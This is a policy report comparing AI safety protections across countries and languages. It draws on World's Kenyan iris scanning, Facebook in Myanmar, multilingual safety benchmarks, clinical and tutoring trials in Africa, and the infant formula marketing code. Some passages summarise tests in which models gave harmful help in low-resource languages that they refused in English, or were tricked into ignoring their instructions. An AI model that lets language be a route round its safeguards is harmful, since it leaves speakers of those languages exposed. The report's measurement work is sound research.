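When World launched in Kenya in July 2023, thousands of people queued in Nairobi to be scanned in exchange for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). The government suspended the scanning within days. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that World had collected the data unlawfully, because it had not properly assessed the privacy risks and because consent induced with cryptocurrency was not valid. The court gave World seven days to delete the data. In the same week, Indonesia's digital ministry suspended World's registration, saying that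 one of the local companies involved was unregistered and had operated under another company's licence.

World also scanned people in strict countries such as Spain and Germany, where data protection authorities ordered it to stop scanning or to delete data. Kenya and Indonesia had data protection laws too, so World seems to have moved faster than regulators almost everywhere, including in Europe.

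The payments are better evidence of arbitrage. Until 2025, World scanned people's eyes in the United States, where the legal status of cryptocurrency was uncertain, but did not give them its tokens. The Kenyan court later objected to the payments as an inducement. The offer also meant more in Nairobi, where $50 was several days' wages for many people. An identical offer can put much more pressure on a poor customer than a rich one, just as identical tins of formula were more dangerous where the water was unclean.

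### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious harm linked to a technology company's neglect of a small market came before today's chatbots. During the 2010s, Facebook became the main way that people in Myanmar used the internet. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts. Users spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, on Facebook for years before Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country in 2017. United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for those spreading hate.

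After its neglect of Myanmar became a scandal, Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough there, and it hired about 100 Burmese speakers to review posts. Under-investment fits these facts better than arbitrage. The company had entered the market barely able to read Burmese, and there is little evidence that it considered Myanmar's law at all. It is unknown how much of the violence better moderation would have prevented, since the army had its own reasons and means.

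### How common are such differences?

Cases like these cannot show how often AI companies protect people less where the law is weak, because they come from journalists investigating scandals and companies announcing differences they are willing to defend. Safeguards that work the same in every country go unreported, which makes arbitrage look too common. Safeguards that a company has quietly left out in a country where nobody tests for them also go unreported, which makes it look too rare. The cases don't show which effect is larger.

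The selection also favours large companies and large countries. Companies notice regulators and journalists in Indonesia, India and Brazil. A gap in Chad or Laos would be less likely to become known, although weak protection might matter more there.

A better estimate would need a sample that wasn't selected for scandals. Researchers could list every safeguard in the ten most popular chatbots, then check each one on the same day with accounts registered in 30 countries with different laws, incomes and languages. They would need local phone numbers and payment cards, since a VPN alone may not show what residents see. Repeating the test after a country changed its law would show whether the safeguards changed too. The website-tracking studies did much of this for cookies, but cookies are easier to count than a chatbot's refusals to make fake nude images of strangers.

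## Tests of whether AI models are equally safe in every language

Two neighbours in Lagos can use the same chatbot and get different protection because one types in English and the other in Yoruba. This can happen even when no law or server setting treats them differently, because the model may have learned less about handling harmful requests in Yoruba. Outsiders can measure this gap more easily than they can sample product releases, and researchers have published many tests of it since the start of 2025.

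### How a language test works

Researchers write a set of requests, translate them into several languages and send every version to the same model. Some requests are harmful, such as asking for ways to cheat in online exams. Others are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as asking for ways to get an edge in online exams. A grader, such as a native speaker or a second AI model, then checks whether each answer helps with a harmful request (an unsafe answer) or turns down a harmless one (a wrongful refusal). Some tests also grade whether the answer is accurate and well written.

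The refusal rate alone can be a misleading measure of safety. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused every harmful request in Hausa, but 96.2% of those refusals were of low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. Often it had not engaged with the Hausa text.

A model that gives off-target answers to harmful requests because it understands a language poorly may become more dangerous as its grasp of the language improves. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that off-target answers to one set of harmful requests in Amharic fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. The test therefore counts off-target answers separately from refusals.

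Machine translation can introduce errors that spoil a test. When Canadian testers translated requests into Cantonese, the software repeatedly produced Mandarin instead, and a native speaker had to correct the translations heavily. Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it does not reliably keep the accents and dots that distinguish Yoruba words. Requests can also be invalid even when the translation is accurate. The Canadian testers had written their Cantonese requests for Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law and culture, which made some of the requests invalid.

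AI graders are cheap, but they share some weaknesses with the models they grade. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to label 1,500 answers. The AI grader matched the speakers' majority verdict 80% of the time in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba and 57% in Amharic. Two newer graders did only slightly better overall. A gap of a few percentage points in Amharic could therefore be due to grading error.

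### The joint test by national institutes

The largest government test is a joint exercise from February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise, and bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. They tested two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

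Each language had up to 699 requests, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Where human and AI graders disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English score. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

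Vij and colleagues also found that human and AI graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. Tests that rely only on AI graders may therefore make models look safer than they are.

The exercise used most languages only once, with few graders, and both models are now old. The institutes' next joint exercise, in July 2025, was about AI agents, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise since then.

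A newer academic test found an even smaller gap between major languages. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) sent 14 models 2,680 harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. An answer scored 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial help and 0 for full compliance. Two models scored 1 overall because their companies' filters blocked every request before the model could answer. For the other 12, the average score across all four languages was about 0.03 lower than the score in English alone. English made up a quarter of the combined set, so the gap between English and the other three was nearer 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, scoring 0.65 in English and about 0.49 in the other languages.

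### African languages

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests in Zulu and other low-resource languages that it refused in English. The gap has since narrowed a great deal in some models. Akinode and colleagues gave several models the same 100 harmful requests in English, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. People corrected the translations, and the requests used no tricks to get around safeguards.

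| Model | Harmful answers in English | Average in seven African languages | Worst African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | Amharic, 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | Yoruba, 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | Yoruba, 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | Igbo, 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | Xhosa, 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8% | Yoruba, 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 18% | Chichewa, 29% |
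| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | Yoruba, 30% |

The gap fell from 12 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-4o to about 2 in GPT-5.2. Anthropic's large model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a similarly small gap, but its smaller, cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a gap of 30 points. The AI grader was unreliable in Yoruba, so the 58% figure is rough, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference that large. If companies give smaller models to people who pay little or nothing, users in poor countries may benefit less from this progress than the best models' results suggest.

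Akinode and colleagues also tried requests with African settings, such as one about cheating in Ugandan school exams. Across all their requests and 16 models, harmful answers were almost as common in English (16%) as in African languages (17%). Models refused less often in African languages (about 63% of the time, compared with 78% in English) and gave more off-target answers (20%, compared with 6%).

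The overall gap in harmful answers was so small partly because the African settings also caused more failures in English. Across nine models, the average share of harmful answers in English rose from 6% to 17% when the original 100 requests were adapted to African settings. Safeguards may therefore depend on familiar names and institutions as well as on language, but the adapted requests were also more detailed, which may explain part of the increase.

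*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in ten African languages, using scenarios that native speakers had checked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety in African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 32.2 and 76.0.

Language quality fell further than safety in the first two models. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 99.0 in English to 86.2, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 93.3 to 69.0. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have favoured Luna. Vij and colleagues had avoided this risk by choosing a grader from a different model family.

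### South and South-East Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (2026) suggests a much larger problem in South Asia, with identical requests receiving the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time. But this measure is very demanding. If each of twelve translations independently had an 85% chance of getting the expected label, all twelve would get it only 14% of the time. The results for single models are less alarming, with a consistency of 85% for Grok 3 and 77.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inconsistent labels also don't show whether answers in South Asian languages were more dangerous than those in English.

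Testing in South-East Asia began with a narrow range of harms. In February 2025, the safety part of *SEA-HELM* (2025), a regional test suite from the research programme AI Singapore, tested only whether models could detect toxic language in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. By December, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) had tested 20 models on requests with human-verified translations and safety labels.

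Some languages still had no such test. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter for eight South-East Asian languages. The filter's developers left out Khmer, Lao and many others because no benchmark existed for them. Without a test, a company can release a chatbot in Cambodia, and the government can allow it, without either knowing how often the chatbot fails in Khmer.

### From a gap in rates to unsafe answers

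*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The difference between these rates does not show how many people get unsafe answers, because most requests people make are harmless.

Suppose a chatbot built on this model receives a million requests in these five languages, and one in every 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests, of which 9.3% get unsafe answers:

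1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.093 = 93 unsafe answers per million requests

The same calculation for English gives zero, but with only 75 requests tested, the true rate could be as high as nearly 5% of such requests, which would mean about 50 unsafe answers per million. Small AI models also produced the translations and grades, so the 93 is a rough estimate too.

If one request in 1,000 were harmful, GPT-5.2's rates on the 100 translated requests in *TukaBench* would mean about 29 unsafe answers per million requests in African languages and 10 in English. If one in 100 were harmful, both numbers would be ten times higher. The share of harmful requests therefore matters as much as the language gap, and it probably varies by country.

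### What companies publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes how the company tested the models before release, includes tests with harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without any added instructions or filters, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests and wrongly refused none of the harmless ones. With the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its Claude app, it gave harmless answers to 99.53% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

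These figures combine all seven languages, so they could hide a serious failure in one of them. If the model had scored 99% in six languages and 69% in the seventh, its average would have been about 94.7%. A hidden failure that large is unlikely, because Anthropic attributes most of the model's shortfall against its previous release to one subject, illegal drugs. *Section 8*, a summary of the company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports minimal differences across the same seven languages. But all seven are major languages, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe the model is in Hausa or Khmer.

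The card does cover Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa in a test of general knowledge, where the model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages. But a model can score well on such a test in a language and still have weak safeguards in it.

The improvement from added instructions matters for people who use Claude through another company's app, because that company has to write the safety instructions itself. Customers of a chatbot built on the model by a developer in Nairobi, for example, may get weaker protection than users of Anthropic's own app, even in English.

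Outside tests show more about how OpenAI's and Google's models perform in particular languages. GPT-5.2, for example, gave harmful answers to none of the translated requests in Swahili but to 8% of them in Yoruba. On Akinode and colleagues' full set, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave few harmful answers in either English (2.1%) or African languages (2.4%). However, its off-target answers rose from 22% in English to 44% in African languages, so many of its users would have been safe but not helped.

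### Health, crises, scams and politics

Most of these tests measure whether a model would help someone do harm. A consumer is more likely to be harmed by bad advice or a refusal to help, and fewer tests cover these harms in several languages.

One exception is a test of health advice in which a model did worst in English. *HerHealthEval* (2026) used 540 matched messages about women's health in each of English, French and Arabic to measure how often a model treated a problem as less urgent than it was. The untrained version of the model did this in 71.8% of the relevant cases in English, 63.2% in French and 63.8% in Arabic.

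After the researchers trained the model further on all three languages, the English rate barely changed, but the French and Arabic rates rose to 99.4% because the model had learned to call almost everything routine in those languages. Its answers also became more consistent, so a test that measured only consistency would have shown an improvement. A further correction lowered the rates to between 55.8% and 59.0%, still far too high for a product that people might rely on. These rates are for experimental versions, not a popular chatbot.

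*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) tested three AI systems on local hazards. Even the better systems failed nearly 10% of the time on local health and physical dangers, and one system failed almost a quarter of the time. A model that answers common medical questions well in translation may still miss a danger that local doctors know about.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 99.58% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, across all tested languages. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately 94% of the time, with a wide margin of error. Because the single-message figure combines all languages, it doesn't show whether a Hindi speaker in distress gets help as good as an English speaker's.

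*AIR-BENCH Live* included requests for help with fraud, and models ranged from refusing them all to complying fully. GPT-4o scored 0.25 out of 1. Naphade combined the results from the four languages for this category, so they show that some models readily help scammers, but not which language's speakers are most exposed.

The filters companies put around a model can miss abuse or block harmless speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five filters on implicit hate speech, and none kept both kinds of error below 20% in any language. One flagged between 39% and 62% of harmless messages, depending on the language. Facebook's failure to moderate Burmese shows how serious the effects of missed hate speech can be, but a filter this strict would also block harmless messages from many of the people it was meant to protect.

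Chatbots' political answers can also vary by language. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which scholars at American universities asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It said in English that China is generally not considered one, but in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers attributed such differences to training text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that the governments had set out to influence chatbots.

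The Meta Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's decisions on speech, asked ten models seven political questions in English from Australia. The models were much less willing to criticise the authorities in countries that punish such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, than those in Japan or the United States. The board could not determine why. Strict speech laws abroad may be limiting the answers users get in a freer country, which is a different problem from companies exploiting weak consumer law.

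### Why under-investment explains more than arbitrage

A company cannot easily use weaker safeguards in Yoruba to exploit Nigerian law, because the safeguards are largely part of the model. A Yoruba speaker in London gets the same weaker safeguards, although British law is stricter. In the joint government test, Japanese and Korean were among the languages in which models were worst at resisting tricks, with only about half of answers acceptable for at least one model. Japan and South Korea are rich countries with active regulators, so lax law is a poor explanation for those results.

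The amount of text available in each language fits the results better. In *TukaBench*, Swahili had the most text of the seven African languages and the most consistent results, while Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba had the least text and more off-target answers. Amharic did worse than its amount of text would suggest, perhaps because AI models break its script into pieces inefficiently.

If models are less safe in some languages, the countries with the weakest consumer protection may still get the least safe answers, even if no company has considered their laws. Most speakers of Hausa or Khmer, for example, live in countries where a company has little reason to expect a fine for a bad safety filter.

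Cost is a weaker excuse when a cheap fix exists. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for African languages that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. In another experiment, training an existing small model on their examples raised its score for distinguishing safe and unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. If a company knew that a similar fix would work in its product and left it out only because no regulator required it, the omission would begin to look like arbitrage. But the health experiment shows that further training can also make a model worse in some languages, so a company would have to test each language.

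These language tests would miss many differences between countries. Akinode and colleagues, for example, sent their requests through developer interfaces, not through consumer apps registered in Kenya or Ethiopia. Their results would not have shown any age check or filter that a company switched on by location.

Researchers could test whether safety differs by country by asking the same questions in Portuguese through the consumer app in Lisbon, São Paulo and Maputo. Because the language would be the same, it could not explain weaker protection for the Mozambican user. Including Brazil would help separate the effects of law and income, because it is poorer than Portugal but has a data protection authority that has already forced Meta to change its conduct. A similar test could compare French in Paris and Dakar, then French and Wolof within Dakar. If the French answers were equally safe in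 both cities but the Wolof answers were less safe, that would be strong evidence of under-investment in Wolof.

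## What field trials show, and how far the comparison with formula holds

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues give these figures in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* to explain why clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care in Kenya. Where doctors and teachers are this scarce, an imperfect AI system might be better than what people have now, so withholding it until it meets the strictest standards could do more harm than releasing it early. Trials in several African countries have begun to test whether the benefits are real.

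### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The trial tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks leading questions instead of giving answers. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

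The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead after adjustment for students' starting scores (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). That would move a median student to the 60th percentile. Google equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. This sounds large partly because students there often learn little in a year.

The strongest students gained most. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35, while grade 7 classes with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Only 16 classes were in grade 7, so that result is uncertain.

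Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the trial, and a Google employee led the writing of the report. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The trial measured the effect of the whole package, including the devices and structured group work, so it can't show how much the chatbot contributed. It also doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

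The students also had far more supervision than an ordinary user. Their teachers had five to six hours of training, prepared the opening questions, walked around the class during the exercise and led a discussion afterwards. A monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed faults. Google locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning. This mattered because attempts to get direct answers made up about a quarter of the conversations in the first week, weighted by length, and 5% over the whole trial. A teenager alone with a free subscription could leave Guided Learning and have the chatbot do the homework. The trial is good evidence for teacher-led use, but provides little evidence about teenagers using a chatbot on their own.

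### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may ignore its advice.

In early 2025 Penda randomly gave the tool to half its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

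Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse the results.

Agweyu and colleagues ran a more independent trial from April to July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Six Kenyan family doctors again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying within 14 days.

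Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, which was reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. But the adjusted result was compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

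These patients had protections that someone asking ChatGPT about a child's fever lacks. A trained person examined them, measured their vital signs and decided whether to follow the tool's advice. Penda had adapted the tool to Kenyan guidelines, and an independent board monitored safety during the trial. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

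Training mattered too. In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a drop that could have been due to chance. The larger reduction came after Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'.

### Trials in Nigeria and among Kenyan businesses

Better notes do not always mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers drafted care plans for 660 patients and revised them after receiving AI feedback. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, so the AI could not affect anyone's care.

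Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The reviewers in Korom and colleagues' study had also seen only notes, so some of the errors that the tool appeared to prevent may have been gaps in the notes rather than mistakes in care.

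The health workers in Kano followed about a third of the AI's recommendations. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Letting a person make the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard if that person can't tell good advice from bad.

A trial with Kenyan business owners was closer to ordinary use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* explains that half of 640 owners received a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp in 2023 and decided for themselves what to do with its advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar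 questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

### The comparison with formula as an argument

Critics of early AI releases can build an argument from the history of infant formula with five premises:

1. The product is safe only under conditions that are common in rich countries and often missing in poor ones.
2. Buyers cannot judge it for themselves.
3. Free supplies make people dependent on it.
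4. Professionals whom people trust promote it.
5. Regulators cannot intervene.

If all five are true, even a company that sells the same product on the same terms everywhere will harm people in poorer countries, and neither its customers nor their governments can easily prevent it.

With formula, infant deaths rose after Nestlé's arrival mainly in households without clean water. For AI, the closest equivalent to clean water is a person who can catch a mistake. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone in London, they can see a doctor for free, but someone in a remote village may have no clinic nearby. The same bad answer plausibly does more damage in the village, but none of these trials measured whether it does. Researchers could test this by comparing people who live near a clinic with people who live far from one, before and after they get access to a chatbot.

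The evidence that users cannot judge AI advice is much better. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. The AI models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used a source of their own choice.

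Doctors can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of AI training and could consult ChatGPT about invented patients. Those given deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given sound advice. British users and trained doctors both struggle, which supports consumer protection in every country, not only poor ones.

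The evidence for dependence is weak so far. A free AI subscription that lapses, like those in India, is easier to replace than breast milk that has dried up. People could still lose skills through disuse, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians might. But in early results from Penda, clinicians who saw the tool's alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes. The share of their visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who did not see the alerts. Nobody took the tool away to see whether the improvement would last without it.

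A clinic can also come to depend on a supplier, and OpenAI's free credits for Penda resemble Nestlé's free supplies to hospitals. However, Penda chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered the credits, and designed the tool to allow a switch to another company's model.

Trusted professionals do promote AI. Google announced the Sierra Leone results in *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* alongside new programmes to train teachers in AI, and Penda appointed respected clinicians to encourage colleagues to use its tool. But the teachers and clinicians in these trials stayed to supervise, which helped make the product safer, whereas a nurse who handed out formula left the mother to prepare it alone at home.

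Clinicians' enthusiasm is still a poor guide to whether a product works. All the Penda clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, and the health workers in Kano overwhelmingly found its advice helpful. A company could truthfully advertise such approval even if the product did nothing for patients.

Governments can intervene once there is a scandal, but may have no procedure for checking a product beforehand. Indonesia blocked Grok, and Brazil forced Meta to make its opt-out easier to use. Kenya's health ministry approved the first Penda study, but the country's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the later trial went ahead without device approval.

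The comparison with formula therefore holds only in part. There is good evidence that users can't judge the product, and having no one to catch mistakes is plausibly dangerous. This justifies safeguards and monitoring, but not the assumption that chatbots are killing people as formula did.

### Where AI differs from formula

The biggest weakness in the comparison with formula is that a chatbot may reach people who would otherwise have no service, so even mediocre advice could be an improvement. Formula replaced breast milk, which was free and better for most babies.

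But people without a doctor still have their own judgement, and the struggling Kenyan business owners would have done better to rely on theirs. Many patients also have some access to care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. A chatbot could improve that care, but it could also persuade a parent not to seek it.

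*CHEWA* (2025), from the global health organisation PATH, presents an AI voice assistant for Nigerian health workers as an alternative to telephone advice from doctors, which requires ongoing staffing. The assistant could be very useful where no doctor answers the phone, but it might replace a better adviser where a doctor is available.

AI also differs from formula in that a company can correct it after sale. OpenAI, for example, can update ChatGPT for everyone overnight. At Penda, staff who watched clinicians at work found that the advice was arriving too slowly, and engineers fixed the delay within the first month.

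A company can correct a fault only after someone notices it, though, and no one is observing when an ordinary user types in Hausa. An update can also make a product worse, as further training did for one health model in French and Arabic. The ability to correct AI is an advantage only if the company monitors what happens in the countries where it sells. That ability also gives the company less excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed.

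The harms of AI are harder to count than those of formula. Economists could estimate the deaths from formula because Nestlé entered countries in different years and surveys recorded when children died. Chatbots reached much of the world almost at once, and death certificates don't record bad advice from a chatbot. Even the trial by Agweyu and colleagues recorded only 33 deaths and hospital admissions, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof that the tool is equally safe.

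Formula had been on sale in poorer countries for decades before the 2018 estimate of its effect on infant deaths. This weakens the argument, which a defender of early release might make, that nobody should restrict a product over unmeasured harms. Companies also often assume benefits without measuring them. The lack of measurements is a reason to collect better data, not to presume that the product is safe or dangerous.

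### The cost of waiting

Drug regulators have long had to weigh the risk of approving a product too early against the risk of approving it too late. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American FDA, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The United States largely escaped the birth defects that the drug caused in thousands of babies elsewhere.

In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that such caution also harmed patients, because Americans were waiting years longer than Britons for beta blockers, a useful class of heart medicines. Early access brought British patients real benefits, but it also exposed them to risks that Americans avoided. One of the drugs Britain had approved, practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

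The victims of delay are harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients an unavailable medicine would have saved. Regulators may therefore be too cautious. OpenAI similarly complains that health care remains slow to adopt AI, although its models have improved quickly.

The Kenyan results allow a rough estimate of what delay might cost. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the estimate applied to all of them, a one-year delay would mean

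400,000 × 0.005 = 2,000 additional treatment failures

The range runs from 5,200 additional failures to 400 fewer. Most would be unresolved symptoms or other problems short of death, but across a whole country even a small benefit would add up. The tool also costs only about four cents a patient.

In the NPR article carried by Michigan Public, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, says that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, recruiting them would take more than three years. GPT-4o is already an old model, so requiring a trial of that size for every new version might keep all of them off the market.

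A government could let a randomly chosen half of the clinics in a region start using a tool a year before the others, instead of releasing it everywhere immediately or banning it. Patients at the first clinics would get any benefit at once, and researchers could compare deaths and hospital admissions between the two groups. This design suits a supervised tool in clinics better than a general chatbot that anyone can already open on a phone.

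The harm caused by delay is a good reason not to require long trials for products that seem to help, but it does not justify withholding a safeguard a company already has, because switching on an existing age check or privacy option in Kenya need not delay anything.

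## What four decades of monitoring the formula code have found

Since the World Health Assembly adopted the Code in 1981, monitors have recorded how formula companies behave under rules that many countries have never made law. AI safety commitments are also soft law, so this record helps show what such commitments achieve and where they fail.

### What the Code asks of companies

The Code accepts that some babies need formula and restricts only how companies market it. The French food company Danone matches its own rules to the Code's articles in Danone's *Baby Formula Marketing Standards*. The main provisions are:

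| Article | What the Code asks |
|---|---|
| 5 | No advertising to the public, free samples or gifts for mothers, or special offers in shops |
| 6 | No promotion in hospitals or clinics, and no company-paid nurses there |
| 7 | No gifts or payments to health workers for promoting formula |
| 8 | No staff bonuses based on formula sales |
| 9 | Labels that state the benefits of breastfeeding, warn of the dangers of wrong preparation and do not idealise formula |
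| 11 | Companies monitor their own marketing, whatever governments do |

A 2016 resolution extended the Code to milks for children up to age three. The Code now covers infant formula (for babies under six months), follow-up formula (six to twelve months) and growing-up milk (one to three years).

The Code is a recommendation to governments and binds nobody until a country writes it into law. Nestlé's *What is the WHO Code?* says the company follows the Code "as implemented by national governments everywhere in the world". On its own, that policy would give mothers the least protection where the law was weakest. Article 11 was meant to prevent this by making companies responsible for their conduct even where no law exists.

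### How many countries have made it law

WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) counts 148 countries with at least one legal measure based on the Code and 46 with none. Only 37 have laws "substantially aligned" with it, which means a score of at least 75 out of 100, as WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) explains. Legal measures include laws that cover less than half of the provisions, but not voluntary agreements with companies.

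| Year | Some legal measure | Substantially aligned | No legal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 136 | 25 | 58 |
| 2022 | 144 | about 32 | 50 |
| 2024 | 146 | 33 | 48 |
| 2026 | 148 | 37 | 46 |

The 2020 figures come from *Assessing the Effectiveness of Policies Relating to Breastfeeding Promotion, Protection, and Support*. The 2022 figures come from the *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024) by the Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit that rates food companies. Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) adds that the 146 countries with a measure in 2024 had 91% of the world's births.

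Since 2022, each report has added only two countries. At that pace, the last of the remaining 46 would pass a law in about 2072. Some of the recent progress may not be new law, because WHO notes that a few Western Pacific countries had improved their laws since 2024 or found older ones that partly match the Code.

Many of these laws are also hard to enforce. Of the 136 countries with a legal measure in 2020, only 82 had defined penalties for breaches and only 73 had clearly named an agency to monitor companies.

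Rich countries have the same problem. *Are our babies off to a healthy start?* assessed 18 European countries and found that none had fully implemented the Code. Germany and Ukraine scored lowest. Fifteen of the 18 reported that they could fine companies, but only Armenia and Turkey had done so in the previous three years.

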